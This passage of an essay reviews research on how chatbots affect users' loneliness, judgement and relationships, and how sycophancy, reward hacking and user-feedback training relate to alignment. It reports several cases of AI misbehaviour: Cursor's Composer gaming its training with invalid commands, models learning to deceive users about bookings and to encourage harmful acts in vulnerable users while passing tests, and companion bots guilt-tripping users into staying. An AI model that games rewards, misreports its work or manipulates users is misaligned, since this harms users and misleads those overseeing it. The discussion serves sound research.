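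This argument is about incentives and doesn't show that any particular company keeps its users lonely. Muldoon and Parke accept that commercial and user interests partly coincide, since people have some reason to pay for a service they value. They exclude general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT because the companies selling them have different financial incentives. Experiments are needed to determine whether AI companions prolong loneliness.

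### What experiments have found

Four groups of researchers have run randomised experiments that lasted longer than one sitting. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) tested whether a companion chatbot relieves loneliness. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) studied personal advice in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, as did Ibrahim and colleagues, who compared flattering chatbots with neutral ones. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) varied how people talked to a chatbot and what they talked about.

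| Study | Participants | Contact with the chatbot | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, week-long experiment | 676 who finished | 15 minutes a day for 7 days | Reporting loneliness daily without chatting |
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302 UK adults | One 20-minute chat, with a follow-up 2–3 weeks later | Chatting about hobbies |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, three-week experiment | 1,364 US adults | 12 conversations | A neutral chatbot, a challenging one, or none |
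| Fang and colleagues | 981 | Daily use for 4 weeks | Other ways of using the same chatbot |

The clearest benefit is immediate relief from loneliness. In the week-long experiment, people's loneliness averaged 36.6 points out of 100 before a session and 30.7 after it. It fell after every daily session. But loneliness also declined over the week among people who only filled in the survey, and the gap between the two groups didn't widen from day to day. So the experiment shows relief that users could renew each day, with no sign that it built up. The journal version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), accordingly calls the effects "momentary reductions". (Relief that users must keep coming back for would also suit the business that Muldoon and Parke describe, though it would suit an honest one equally well.)

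An earlier experiment in the same series compared a 15-minute chat with other ways of spending the time. Loneliness fell by about 7 points among people who talked to a chatbot and by about the same amount among those who talked to a person. It rose by 5 points among people who sat and did nothing, and watching YouTube made no significant difference. However, the groups were small, with 54 people talking to the chatbot and 46 to a person. The people in the second group also chatted by text with strangers from the same online panel, so the experiment doesn't show how a chatbot compares with a friend.

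The chatbot's manner made a large difference. In a further experiment with 1,381 people, a caring companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points. An assistant that ran on the same model but gave no emotional responses reduced it by 2.1, and a bot limited to grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion had no effect. De Freitas and colleagues attribute most of the difference to whether users felt heard.

Luettgau and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether personal advice from a chatbot has lasting benefits. Participants talked to GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had received personal advice said they had followed it. Even when the stakes were high, they followed it in more than 60% of cases. Yet the advice group's well-being was no better than the control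 group's. It had been slightly worse immediately after the conversation, perhaps because they had just spent 20 minutes discussing their problems rather than their hobbies.

People who followed the advice improved more than people who ignored it. But the same was true of advice about hobbies, so the more likely explanation is that people who are ready to make changes both follow advice and feel better. The study filtered out replies that an automated checker flagged as harmful, a safeguard that ordinary chatbots may lack. Because everyone talked to a chatbot, we can't know from this study how these people would have fared without one. The study does show that a single conversation can influence what people do without improving how they feel.

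Ibrahim and colleagues measured what happens to people's other relationships when they use a sycophantic chatbot. They mainly compared it with a neutral chatbot, whereas Cheng and colleagues had only compared approval with disapproval. After three weeks of conversations about personal dilemmas, people with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for people with the neutral one. This effect is small (*d* = 0.20). A random person from the sycophantic group would be less satisfied than a random person from the neutral group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference between the groups.

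The sycophantic group spent as much time with other people as the neutral group, and their mood was no different. Nor did they become more intellectually humble, although feeling understood by another human tends to make people so. But while the neutral group felt better understood by the humans in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, the gap in the sycophantic group was only 0.13. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that human company came to seem less satisfying because the chatbot had come so close to it. They also checked whether flattery had simply turned people against whoever they were quarrelling with, and found no sign of this after a single conversation.

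In a shorter experiment by the same researchers, people who had one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem, and they felt more strongly that they had already talked it through enough. Both effects were small, but they suggest that a chatbot that agrees with everything is bad for rehearsing a conversation, because the user may come away feeling that the real one is unnecessary. In another experiment, 54.6% of 500 people who tried all three chatbot styles wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt it understood them best.

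The satisfaction result calls for some caution. Ibrahim and colleagues planned in advance to treat satisfaction as an exploratory measure, and they chose dilemmas in which the user was considering something unwise, so that flattery would do real harm. The effect may not appear when someone asks a flattering chatbot about holiday plans.

The longest of the four trials, by Fang and colleagues, assigned people to use a chatbot through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal, non-personal or open-ended topics. It measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on any of these outcomes. (An earlier version of the paper reported several effects of voice and topic, and some accounts of the study still repeat them.) However, people who chose to use the chatbot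 more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. Those who trusted it more also tended to be more dependent on it.

OpenAI's safety researchers worked on this trial with a team at MIT, according to The New York Times' *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They also analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users, and the heaviest users again fared worst on average. This pattern is a warning sign, but the trial randomised how people used the chatbot, not how much they used it. Heavy use could make people lonelier, but a break-up during the trial could also make someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to a chatbot.

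### How many users show signs of trouble

Trials like these can't show how common severe problems are. In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates for ChatGPT alongside *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, which describes changes it made with the help of more than 170 mental health experts. EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* reports that in a given week, an estimated 0.15% of users have conversations that indicate heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Another 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

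The percentages are tiny but the numbers of people are not. If 800 million people use ChatGPT in a week, which is roughly the size of the user base that Luettgau and colleagues cite, 0.15% is 1.2 million and 0.07% is 560,000. OpenAI cautions that such conversations are rare and hard to detect and measure, and the estimates depend on where the company draws its lines. They also don't show what caused the trouble. Some people are suicidal in any week, with or without a chatbot, and some of them will mention it to whatever they happen to be talking to. (Sharma and colleagues' rate for severe attachment to Claude isn't directly comparable, because it counts conversations.)

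In a later post, *Update on mental health related work*, OpenAI describes new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. These are better suited to assessing emotional reliance than tests of single replies, because reliance develops over many exchanges. However, they examine the model's behaviour and don't count how many users are in difficulty.

### Why the results differ

Differences in timing explain some of the apparent disagreement. De Freitas and colleagues measured loneliness minutes after a chat, while Luettgau and colleagues measured well-being weeks after one. A chatbot could make someone less lonely that day without affecting how they are a few weeks later. None of the four trials lasted longer than four weeks, and Ibrahim and colleagues say they don't know whether the effects they found would grow or level off over months or years.

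Who takes part matters at least as much. If 0.15% of users are heavily attached, a trial with 981 people would include one or two of them by chance, and one with 2,302 people would include three or four. Even a severe effect on so few people would barely change the average. The small effects in the trials are therefore consistent with the alarming cases in the news, and the trials are not evidence that these rare cases are harmless. Users' social lives may matter too, since Denton and colleagues' literature review suggests that companions can do lasting good for people who already have a moderate social network.

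Outside the laboratory, lonely people also seek out AI companions. De Freitas and colleagues found that 19.5% of app-store reviews of Replika, a companion app, mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4% of reviews of ChatGPT. If a survey found that Replika's users were lonelier than average, we could therefore conclude very little about how Replika affects them. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly point out that surveys link frequent personal conversations with AI to anxiety and depression, but it is unclear which came first.

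Finally, the answer depends on what researchers measure. A researcher who had measured only mood, or only time spent with others, would have concluded from Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment that sycophancy was harmless. In *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, Petrova (2026) reports on research in which companions seemed to improve users' mental health but harm their real-world relationships. Both results concern emotional health as defined here, and averaging them into one score would hide that they go in opposite directions.

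### Where emotional and epistemic health meet

Emotional and epistemic health often depend on the same people. The two friends the man stopped ringing kept him company and told him when he was wrong, so losing them damages both kinds of health. Ibrahim and colleagues see the central long-term risk of sycophantic AI as the possibility that it weakens the relationships that would otherwise correct its influence on a person's judgement.

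But epistemic and emotional health can change independently. In their three-week experiment, people with the sycophantic chatbot felt no more certain of their views than people with the neutral one, but they increasingly preferred to take personal problems to the chatbot, and this was linked to feeling understood. Accurate beliefs don't always protect people's feelings. Muldoon and Parke borrow the philosopher Tamar Gendler's term "alief", an automatic response that can conflict with what a person believes. A user may know that an AI companion feels nothing and still feel guilty about leaving it alone for the weekend.

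A comforting falsehood can improve a user's emotional health while harming their epistemic health. Suppose a widow asks a chatbot whether her husband was in pain at the end, and it assures her that he wasn't, although it has no way of knowing. She sleeps better, and none of her decisions depend on the answer. The man with the brother also sleeps better after hearing that his reading of the will is right, but he is about to pay a solicitor. Her belief is no better founded than his, but it may do her no harm unless she one day asks for the hospital notes.

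## How users' health and model alignment affect each other

As the case of the man and his brother suggested, a model's alignment and its user's health do not always go together. The four invented cases below use the narrow definition of alignment.

| | Harmless to the user's health | Bad for the user's health |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | A model translates a nurse's notes accurately, as she asked | A model does all of a student's thinking for her, as she asked |
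| Misaligned | A coding agent hides its errors so that its work looks finished | A chatbot flatters users against its developer's rules, and they grow surer of false beliefs |

The student gets exactly what she requests, and an engineer reading the transcripts would see no cause for concern. The damage appears only when she has to work alone. Under a broad definition of alignment, her case would move to the bottom row.

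Composer, a model made by the programming-tools company Cursor, is a real counterpart of the coding agent. Cursor trains it partly on how users respond to it. Composer has to issue commands, for instance to read a file, and Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the training process originally discarded any example containing an invalid command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a low score. Cursor then changed the training to count invalid commands as failures. A programmer who encountered this behaviour would have lost some time. If an agent hides an error from her, she also has a false belief about one piece of software until it breaks, but she can still judge code as well as before.

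Although they can come apart, alignment and users' health may still influence each other.

### How training affects users

Preference training rewards answers that please raters when they read them. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes a model more sycophantic. In their idealised version of training, the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(β*r*), where *r* is the reward model's score for the answer and β is how strongly training favours high scores.

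Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim 20% of the time before this training, and answers that agree score 0.2 points higher than answers that correct the user, the same small bonus as in the earlier flattery example. After training, the model will agree 23% of the time with β at 1, 40% with β at 5, and 65% with β at 10. A model that started at 1% would reach only about 3% with β at 5. A slight preference among raters can therefore produce a strong tendency in the model, but only if the model already had some of that tendency.

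The researchers then tested real reward models on factual questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest. The same training can therefore make a model more sycophantic on a large minority of questions even while making it more truthful on most.

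Reward models can also miss the wider risks to a user's judgement. Sharma and colleagues tested one explicitly trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On a set of artificial prompts, it sometimes preferred the response with more potential to disempower the user.

Shapira and colleagues suspect that the problem gets worse when people rate answers to their own questions, because someone who holds a false belief tends to prefer an answer that agrees with it. They haven't tested this, but a thumbs-up button collects this kind of rating.

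OpenAI added such ratings to the training of GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, for an update it finished releasing on Friday 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

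The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an additional reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, the model did well in automated tests of its behaviour, though none of them tracked sycophancy, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and later described this as "the wrong call." In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a post from the week it withdrew the update, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback."

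The episode is good evidence that a change in training can make a widely used model more sycophantic, but weaker evidence about which change did it. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and described no test that separated the effects of the different changes. The company also did not report whether the update harmed anyone's judgement or relationships. The evidence that sycophancy can cause such harm comes from experiments in which Cheng and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned people to flattering chatbots.

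Most sycophancy may come from the stages of training before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) studied three small models whose developers had published the versions saved after each stage. On three tests of sycophancy, models trained only on ordinary text and example answers scored at least 92% as high as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four.

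Yang and colleagues infer that developers' choice of training data may matter more than raters' tastes. However, larger models that had already gone through preference training wrote many of the example answers, so earlier raters' tastes may have shaped the data indirectly. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a similar effect, in which a model picks up excessive agreement from the teacher model used to produce its training data, even though the data isn't about agreement. Yang and colleagues' result also comes from three small models and may not hold for the much larger models that most people use.

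Sycophancy can affect users whichever stage of training produced it. But the dispute over which stage is responsible matters for the remedy, because a company that corrected only its ratings could leave most of the problem in place.

### Alignment myopia

The short-term feedback that OpenAI blamed is part of a wider problem. Denton and colleagues call it alignment myopia, which means training a model on immediate satisfaction while ignoring how repeated use affects people over time. A rater can tell whether an answer is soothing, but not whether the hundredth such answer will leave somebody less able to cope.

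Some invented numbers show what a correction would involve. The man who quarrelled with his brother asks whether his brother is being selfish. Answer A is yes. Users rate it 0.8 out of 1, and its lasting effect on them is −0.3. Answer B suggests that he talk to a friend who knows them both. It gets a rating of 0.6 and has a lasting effect of +0.1. Suppose the developer trains the model on this reward, where *w* is the weight given to lasting effects:

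reward = rating + *w* × lasting effect

Answer A scores 0.8 − 0.3*w* and answer B scores 0.6 + 0.1*w*, so B scores higher only when *w* exceeds 0.5. If the developer ignores lasting effects, *w* is zero and A scores higher by 0.2.

The threshold is very sensitive to errors in measuring the lasting effect. If the developer underestimated the harm and put A's lasting effect at −0.1, B would need a weight above 1. Good measurements are hard to get. Denton and colleagues point out that studies that follow people over time are hard to run on a large scale, and that a change in someone's life is hard to attribute to one feature of a model. The findings also tend to arrive after developers have built the model and rarely influence how they train the next one.

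Recommender systems, which choose what people see on video and social media sites, show the risk of choosing the wrong measure. Developers first trained them to maximise clicks, views and likes. These proved a poor guide to users' longer-term interests, so platforms began to optimise for long-term value. But they mostly defined that as whether people kept using the service, which people with a compulsive habit also do. If the developer in the example used return visits as the lasting effect, and A scored +0.2 and B scored 0, A would win at every weight.

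After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This could have the same problem, since a user can stay satisfied for years with a chatbot that is bad for them.

Denton and colleagues don't present myopic training as the only cause of the harms they describe. Their claim that most preference data records short-term preferences is fairly uncontroversial, and Sharma and colleagues make the same observation. The claim that training on long-term outcomes would leave users healthier is a prediction, and Denton and colleagues ran no experiment of their own.

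### When a system shapes the preferences it serves

The numbers above are based on a fixed idea of what is good for the man, but his own view of it has changed. Six months ago he would have wanted to know that he was misreading the will, but now he gives a thumbs up to answers that agree with him. If the company trains its next model on his ratings, it will be training on preferences that its last model helped to create.

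Kirk and colleagues note that alignment research has usually treated people's goals as stable and independent of the AI system. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its mathematical model, a person has a "cognitive state" of preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects their evaluations. The system's actions can change this state, so a person may score the same action differently at different times.

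In one example, an AI system can either show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or leave him alone. Bob scores the first exposure at −100, but that exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores every further exposure at +100. The total is zero after two rounds and 100 after three, so a system that maximises his total score over three or more rounds will convert him. This can happen without its developers intending any manipulation, because converting Bob gives the highest score.

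Here the trouble comes from planning further ahead, since a system that looked only one round ahead would leave Bob alone. A system that plans further ahead will avoid clickbait, however, because clickbait earns a high score today but makes users disillusioned with later recommendations. Making systems plan further ahead would therefore remove some reasons to influence people and add others.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which version of a person the system should serve, and find a weakness in each:

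| The system aims for | The weakness |
|---|---|
| High scores at each moment from the person as they are then | It may pay to make the person easier to please |
| A high score from the person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| High scores from the person as they were at the start | The system may hold them to views they would have outgrown |
| High scores from the person as they would have become without it | It can't help them improve beyond that, and may still influence them badly |
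| High scores at each moment, without changing how the person develops | There may be little it can do |
| A high score for the next action only | Clickbait still pays |
| High scores from the one "correct" version of the person | Someone has to decide which version is correct |
| Results that every version of the person likes at least as well as inaction | Inaction may be the only option left |

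Carroll and colleagues suggest that standard RLHF resembles the second rule, because raters judge an answer after it may already have persuaded them. The last rule is the safest, but it forbids the system from doing anything in Bob's case. Carroll and colleagues still don't think the task is hopeless. People generally manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it.

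These results cover simplified cases. They show what a system would do if its training worked perfectly, but not how often real training has that effect.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, looked for such behaviour in actual language models. They took small models that already had safety training and repeatedly retrained them on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Some of these users wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Others wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and they couldn't see the error. Within a few rounds, the models learned to encourage the drug-taking and to claim that the booking had gone through.

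In a further test, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify these users from descriptions of their character, and it gave them harmful encouragement while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored no worse on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity than it had before the training.

The researchers tried two remedies, and neither worked reliably. Mixing in safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, though the model did better on the standard tests. When they used another model to filter out bad conversations, the lies about bookings stopped, but the model being trained then learned to talk users out of booking.

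The main limitation is that the researchers simulated the users and set them up to reward bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority of real users probably do the same, and that the 2% result shows how few it would take. The finding applies less to training on paid raters, because a model normally has no information about the rater who will judge its answer and so can't single out the vulnerable ones. It could still learn tricks that work on raters in general.

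Companies have since moved closer to the conditions of this experiment. OpenAI's withdrawn update used real thumbs-up ratings, and Cursor can retrain Composer on users' responses about every five hours. Besides issuing broken commands, Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user questions, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks harder to get away with, since people trying to get work done are unforgiving. That seems right for code, which either runs or doesn't, but it is less reassuring for the man with the will, who doesn't know he is mistaken and so has no reason to complain.

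Each step from users back to models has some support, but none of these studies followed the complete loop, in which a model changes real people, those changes affect their ratings, and the new ratings change the next model.

### Why oversight needs people who can judge

People influence models through ratings, but also by checking the models' work, investigating complaints and deciding whether to release or withdraw a system. If heavy AI use weakens the expertise people need to check AI output, as Denton and colleagues warn, then keeping models aligned depends partly on users' epistemic health.

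Suppose a programmer reviews 1,000 changes written by an AI system. Fifty are faulty and she catches 80% of those, so ten get through. Five years later, a better system makes only 20 faulty changes in 1,000, but she is out of practice and catches 40%, so twelve get through. The result is slightly worse even though the system is much better. If the system has learned to hide some of the remaining faults, as the booking models did, she may catch even fewer.

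In the GPT-4o episode, the only warning OpenAI describes before the release came from experienced testers who sensed a problem but couldn't quantify it. A company whose testers had lost the ability to notice such problems, or had never developed it, would have had no warning.

Emotional reliance could also weaken oversight. Kirk and colleagues argue that deepening relationships with AI systems may compromise people's ability to control those systems. Someone who depends on a chatbot for company has a reason to overlook its faults and to oppose its withdrawal. There are already signs of this. Yang and colleagues mention a backlash against OpenAI from users who had come to depend on GPT-4o.

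The evidence for this link is mostly indirect. The experiments with fractions and the study of cancer specialists found that people lost skill at sums and medical work. People who evaluate AI models may lose skill in the same way, but this is only a reasonable guess.

### From individuals to institutions

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues extend the worry from individuals to whole societies. They argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if no AI system seized power and every system were aligned with its designers' intentions.

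Kulveit and colleagues begin with why economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. The other is that these institutions need people's work and thought. A state that depends on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials has to take some account of what they want. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

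AI could take away much of people's influence over the economy and government. In the United States, payments for labour have long made up about 60% of economic output, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. If AI replaced most workers, people would lose the wages that pay for much of that spending, and with them most of their influence over what the economy produces. A government that taxed AI companies' profits instead of citizens' incomes would have less reason to represent citizens. Competition would make the change hard to resist, because a firm that insisted on close human oversight could lose business to one that didn't. The firms that gained could also spend their money on influencing laws and public opinion, which would spread the problem from the economy to the state and culture.

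The connection to users' health is mainly through culture. Harmful ideas have always spread, but an ideology that badly damaged the communities that held it tended to disappear along with them. Ideas that AI systems create and pass on wouldn't face that limit. AI could also discover much faster which messages exploit people's weaknesses. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI companions to become common, because the companions offer patience and affection that most people can't easily get from one another.

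Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggest that the process might begin when people compete with others who use AI, which will probably happen before they have to compete with independent AI systems. If those who let AI make their value judgements work faster and win most of the contracts, important work would reflect people's values less and less, even though a person still signed it.

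Kulveit and colleagues support their case with history and economics, but they haven't tested it, and its central mechanism doesn't depend on users' health. People could reason well and have close friends and still lose influence because employers and governments no longer needed them. Healthy users would be better at deliberate steering, such as voting, because people have to understand what is happening to object to it, but they couldn't make employers and governments need them again. The argument therefore gives more support to the claim that aligning models is not enough than to the claim that protecting users' health would fill the gap.

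### How much depends on ordinary users

There is a good case that users' health has little effect on model alignment, because experts and automated checks do most of the oversight. When choosing reward signals, OpenAI considers correctness, safety and consistency with its written rules, as well as whether users like the answers. Before a release, the company runs automated tests and its own experts try the model. For the most advanced models, people inside and outside the company also try to make the model misbehave. The last step is a small trial with ordinary users.

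Human feedback also makes up a smaller share of training than it once did. Sharma and colleagues note that developers now often use synthetic data based on written principles, though human feedback remains central. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks to train Composer 2.5 as it did for the previous version. In one type of task, the model rebuilds a program's missing feature and the program's tests determine the reward, so the user's state of mind has no influence on the score. If Yang and colleagues are right, even sycophancy comes mostly from material that developers selected. Millions of people could become worse at reasoning without making the next model less aligned, as long as enough competent specialists remained.

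This case is irrelevant to the link from training to users, because a model can harm people who have no influence over it. As an objection to the link from users to models, it is strongest for code and mathematics, where developers can often test whether an answer is right. It is weaker for personal advice, because no test can show whether the man should ring his brother, so developers have to rely more on what people like and on expert opinion. In April 2025 OpenAI had both kinds of evidence, and it gave more weight to the approval of a small number of users than to the doubts of its experts.

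Automated checks also have faults. Cursor acknowledges that training on many artificial tasks can lead to unexpected reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task as intended. In one of the models that Yang and colleagues studied, agreement with users' opinions rose by 2.2 percentage points during preference training, then by another 11.7 points in a final stage that rewarded answers a computer could verify.

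The specialists also use AI. Shapira and colleagues disclose that AI models contributed to the ideas, software and writing of their paper on sycophancy, and Yang and colleagues used AI models to help carry out their study and to judge which answers were sycophantic. This doesn't make their results wrong. But if heavy use of AI weakens judgement, its effect on the few thousand people who train and test models may matter more for alignment than its effect on a billion ordinary users, and those few thousand probably use AI more than almost anyone.

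## The argument for widening AI ethics to users

The main argument for widening AI ethics starts from the influence that models have on their users. It has four premises:

1. AI systems foreseeably affect users' epistemic and emotional health.
2. Those effects matter morally, whether or not users complain.
3. Making models aligned in the usual sense doesn't prevent the harmful effects.
4. The people who study and build AI can do something about them.

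So AI ethics should cover users' epistemic and emotional health. The argument doesn't require that AI harms most people or that anyone should stop them from using it.

### Foreseeable effects

The "foreseeably" condition is easy to meet. If a company with a billion users makes a change that badly affects one user in a thousand, it should expect to harm a million people, even though the average user will notice nothing. The experiments on flattery, writing assistants and fractions also leave little doubt that AI can shift people's confidence, opinions and performance within an hour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes another experiment, in which 2,784 people did a labelling task with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct the system's mistakes when a correction took extra effort or when they had a favourable attitude towards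 AI.

Effects on "health" are harder to establish, because epistemic and emotional health are capacities. Someone can change their mind about fracking after an hour with a slanted writing assistant and still be just as able to think about it. There is some evidence that capacities suffer too. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) describes a trial in which almost 1,000 management consultants took on unfamiliar data science tasks. Those with AI did the tasks better, but they were worse at answering technical questions about the new skills and at spotting the AI's limitations, and they had more confidence in it. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of clinicians whose ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of working with it.

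The evidence on emotional capacities is weaker. Bengio and colleagues found no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem, and they cite studies suggesting that already vulnerable people use AI more. So the premise is secure for beliefs and judgement over short periods, plausible for skills that people stop practising, and uncertain for lasting emotional health.

### Effects that users don't complain about

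People who have picked up a false belief from a chatbot rarely complain about it. Whether an unnoticed effect like this matters may depend on what makes a life go well, and philosophers disagree about that. Laukkonen and colleagues sort the theories into four families, according to which a good life consists of happiness, getting what one wants, having certain goods such as close relationships and understanding, or exercising human capacities well.

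The man who quarrelled with his brother has lost two friends and misunderstands the will, so he is doing badly if relationships and understanding are good in themselves. He is probably also doing badly if good judgement is part of living well. If living well means getting what he wants, the answer depends on which want we consider, because he wants agreement tonight but also wants to know where he stands before he pays a solicitor. The happiness theory is the only one on which he might be doing well, and only until the case reaches court.

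Wants can conflict in less dramatic cases too. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) gives the example of someone whose wish to quickly satisfy their curiosity undermines their long-term ability to understand the subject. Such a user may never complain, because the chatbot gives them what they want at the time.

The premise is most open to challenge when a user understands the drawbacks and accepts them. Suppose a man who has lived alone for thirty years decides, after careful thought, that he prefers his AI companion to the trouble of meeting people. If we say his emotional health has declined, we seem to be correcting him about how to live. A defender of the premise can reply that an effect may be important enough to study and to tell users about, even if no one has the right to prevent it. Whether a company may act on it against the man's wishes is a separate question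 about paternalism.

### What alignment in the usual sense leaves out

In engineering terms, alignment with people's intentions is a requirement for a system, and meeting it doesn't make the system safe. A ladder can hold exactly the weight in its specification and still be dangerous if the designers forgot that people carry tools up it. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) distinguishes alignment from safety and warns that confusing them has let builders neglect safety because their systems work as intended.

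However, much of the best-documented harm to users comes from sycophancy, which most people would call a failure of alignment. The *Preliminary Report* (2026) of the United Nations' panel of 40 scientists and other experts on AI lists sycophancy among the main alignment risks, next to deception and loss of control. If developers eliminated sycophancy, the man with the brother would hear on the first evening that he had misread the will. This suggests that users need better alignment rather than a wider ethics.

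Given this objection, the premise should be only that alignment in the usual sense doesn't prevent all the harmful effects. Some would remain even with a perfectly honest model. The assistant in Liu and colleagues' fraction experiments had the right answers, and its users still did worse when they worked on their own. An AI companion that never flattered anyone could still be so patient and available that its user stopped ringing his sister. In these cases the help is accurate and the user asked for it, so someone checking the model's answers would find nothing to correct.

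### What researchers and companies can do

Companies can change how their products treat people, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its sycophantic update. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest a more deliberate change called critical AI feedback, in which the assistant would sometimes ask questions that make users think instead of giving them a finished answer. They tried this by giving the model DeepSeek V3.2 a short standing instruction to protect the user's cognitive abilities. The model gave a long answer to a cooking request without the instruction, but first asked the user relevant questions when it had the instruction. Developers could also reward such behaviour in training.

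Chalkidis and Søgaard propose either suggesting that compulsive chatbot users stop or enforcing limits on their time. The limits would be technically easy to enforce, since companies already cut off free users for several hours once they use up their allowance.

We don't know how well any of this would work. Chalkidis and Søgaard present three toy examples and no results from users, and a student whose chatbot answered her with questions might switch to one that wrote the essay for her. Long-term studies could test this, but *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* warns that the technology itself threatens the validity of any such study. A three-year study that began today might report on a chatbot that people had stopped using two years earlier. AI researchers also have limited expertise in psychology, as Chalkidis and Søgaard say of themselves. Denton and colleagues describe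 alignment as one of many points of intervention.

These problems limit how much AI researchers can achieve, but the premise only requires that they can do something. A company can at least stop rewarding its model for answers that the company has good reason to think are bad for people.

### From the premises to the conclusion

Someone could accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion. Cars make people walk less, which is bad for their hearts, and car makers could presumably do something about it, but we mostly leave that problem to doctors and town planners. The argument needs a further reason why users' health belongs in AI ethics and not just in medicine or consumer protection.

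There is a reasonable argument for widening AI ethics to cover users' epistemic and emotional health. A chatbot affects its users through what it writes, and its developer can change that while a doctor can't. Developers also hold most of the evidence about these effects. Bengio and colleagues point out that outsiders have limited access to real conversations, so they struggle to assess how chatbots affect people. Since AI ethics already deals with manipulation and companionship, including users' health would be a small step.

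Two of the main proposals include users' epistemic and emotional health in *alignment*. This is a bigger step than including it in AI ethics, because alignment is a property of models, and the word could keep that meaning while other people studied users.

### Three proposals

Kirk and colleagues propose socioaffective alignment, in which developers align AI systems with human goals while accounting for how a system and its user influence each other, socially and emotionally. Other researchers had already studied how markets, institutions and cultures shape AI, but Kirk and colleagues focus on a single user and a single system. They point to aviation and workplace safety, where studying people's attention and biases proved crucial.

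Kirk and colleagues fear "social reward hacking". A cleaning robot rewarded for clearing up mess may learn to knock over vases to create more of it. Similarly, a chatbot rewarded for long conversations may learn to use affection or guilt to keep people talking, at the expense of their long-term well-being. Replika's chatbots have discouraged users from deleting the app. The researchers think the problem may be worst when neither the system nor the user intends it, because people can recognise an outside attacker and defend themselves.

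Debates about alignment often concern conflicts between people, such as over whose values a model should follow. Kirk and colleagues add three dilemmas that arise within one person, and link each to a basic psychological need.

A person's present and future selves can want different things. A student wants an essay tonight, but she also wants to be able to write one in June. A system could protect her need for competence by deliberately adding some friction before it helps.

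It can also become hard to separate a person's own wishes from those the system has shaped, which threatens autonomy. After six months of hearing that he is right, the man with the brother wants to hear it again, and it is unclear how much of that wish is his own. Kirk and colleagues admit that legitimate changes of mind are hard to tell apart from undue influence.

Finally, relationships with AI can compete with relationships with people. The housebound woman's chatbot may meet part of her need for connection, but if it never disagrees with her, she may become less able to handle people who do.

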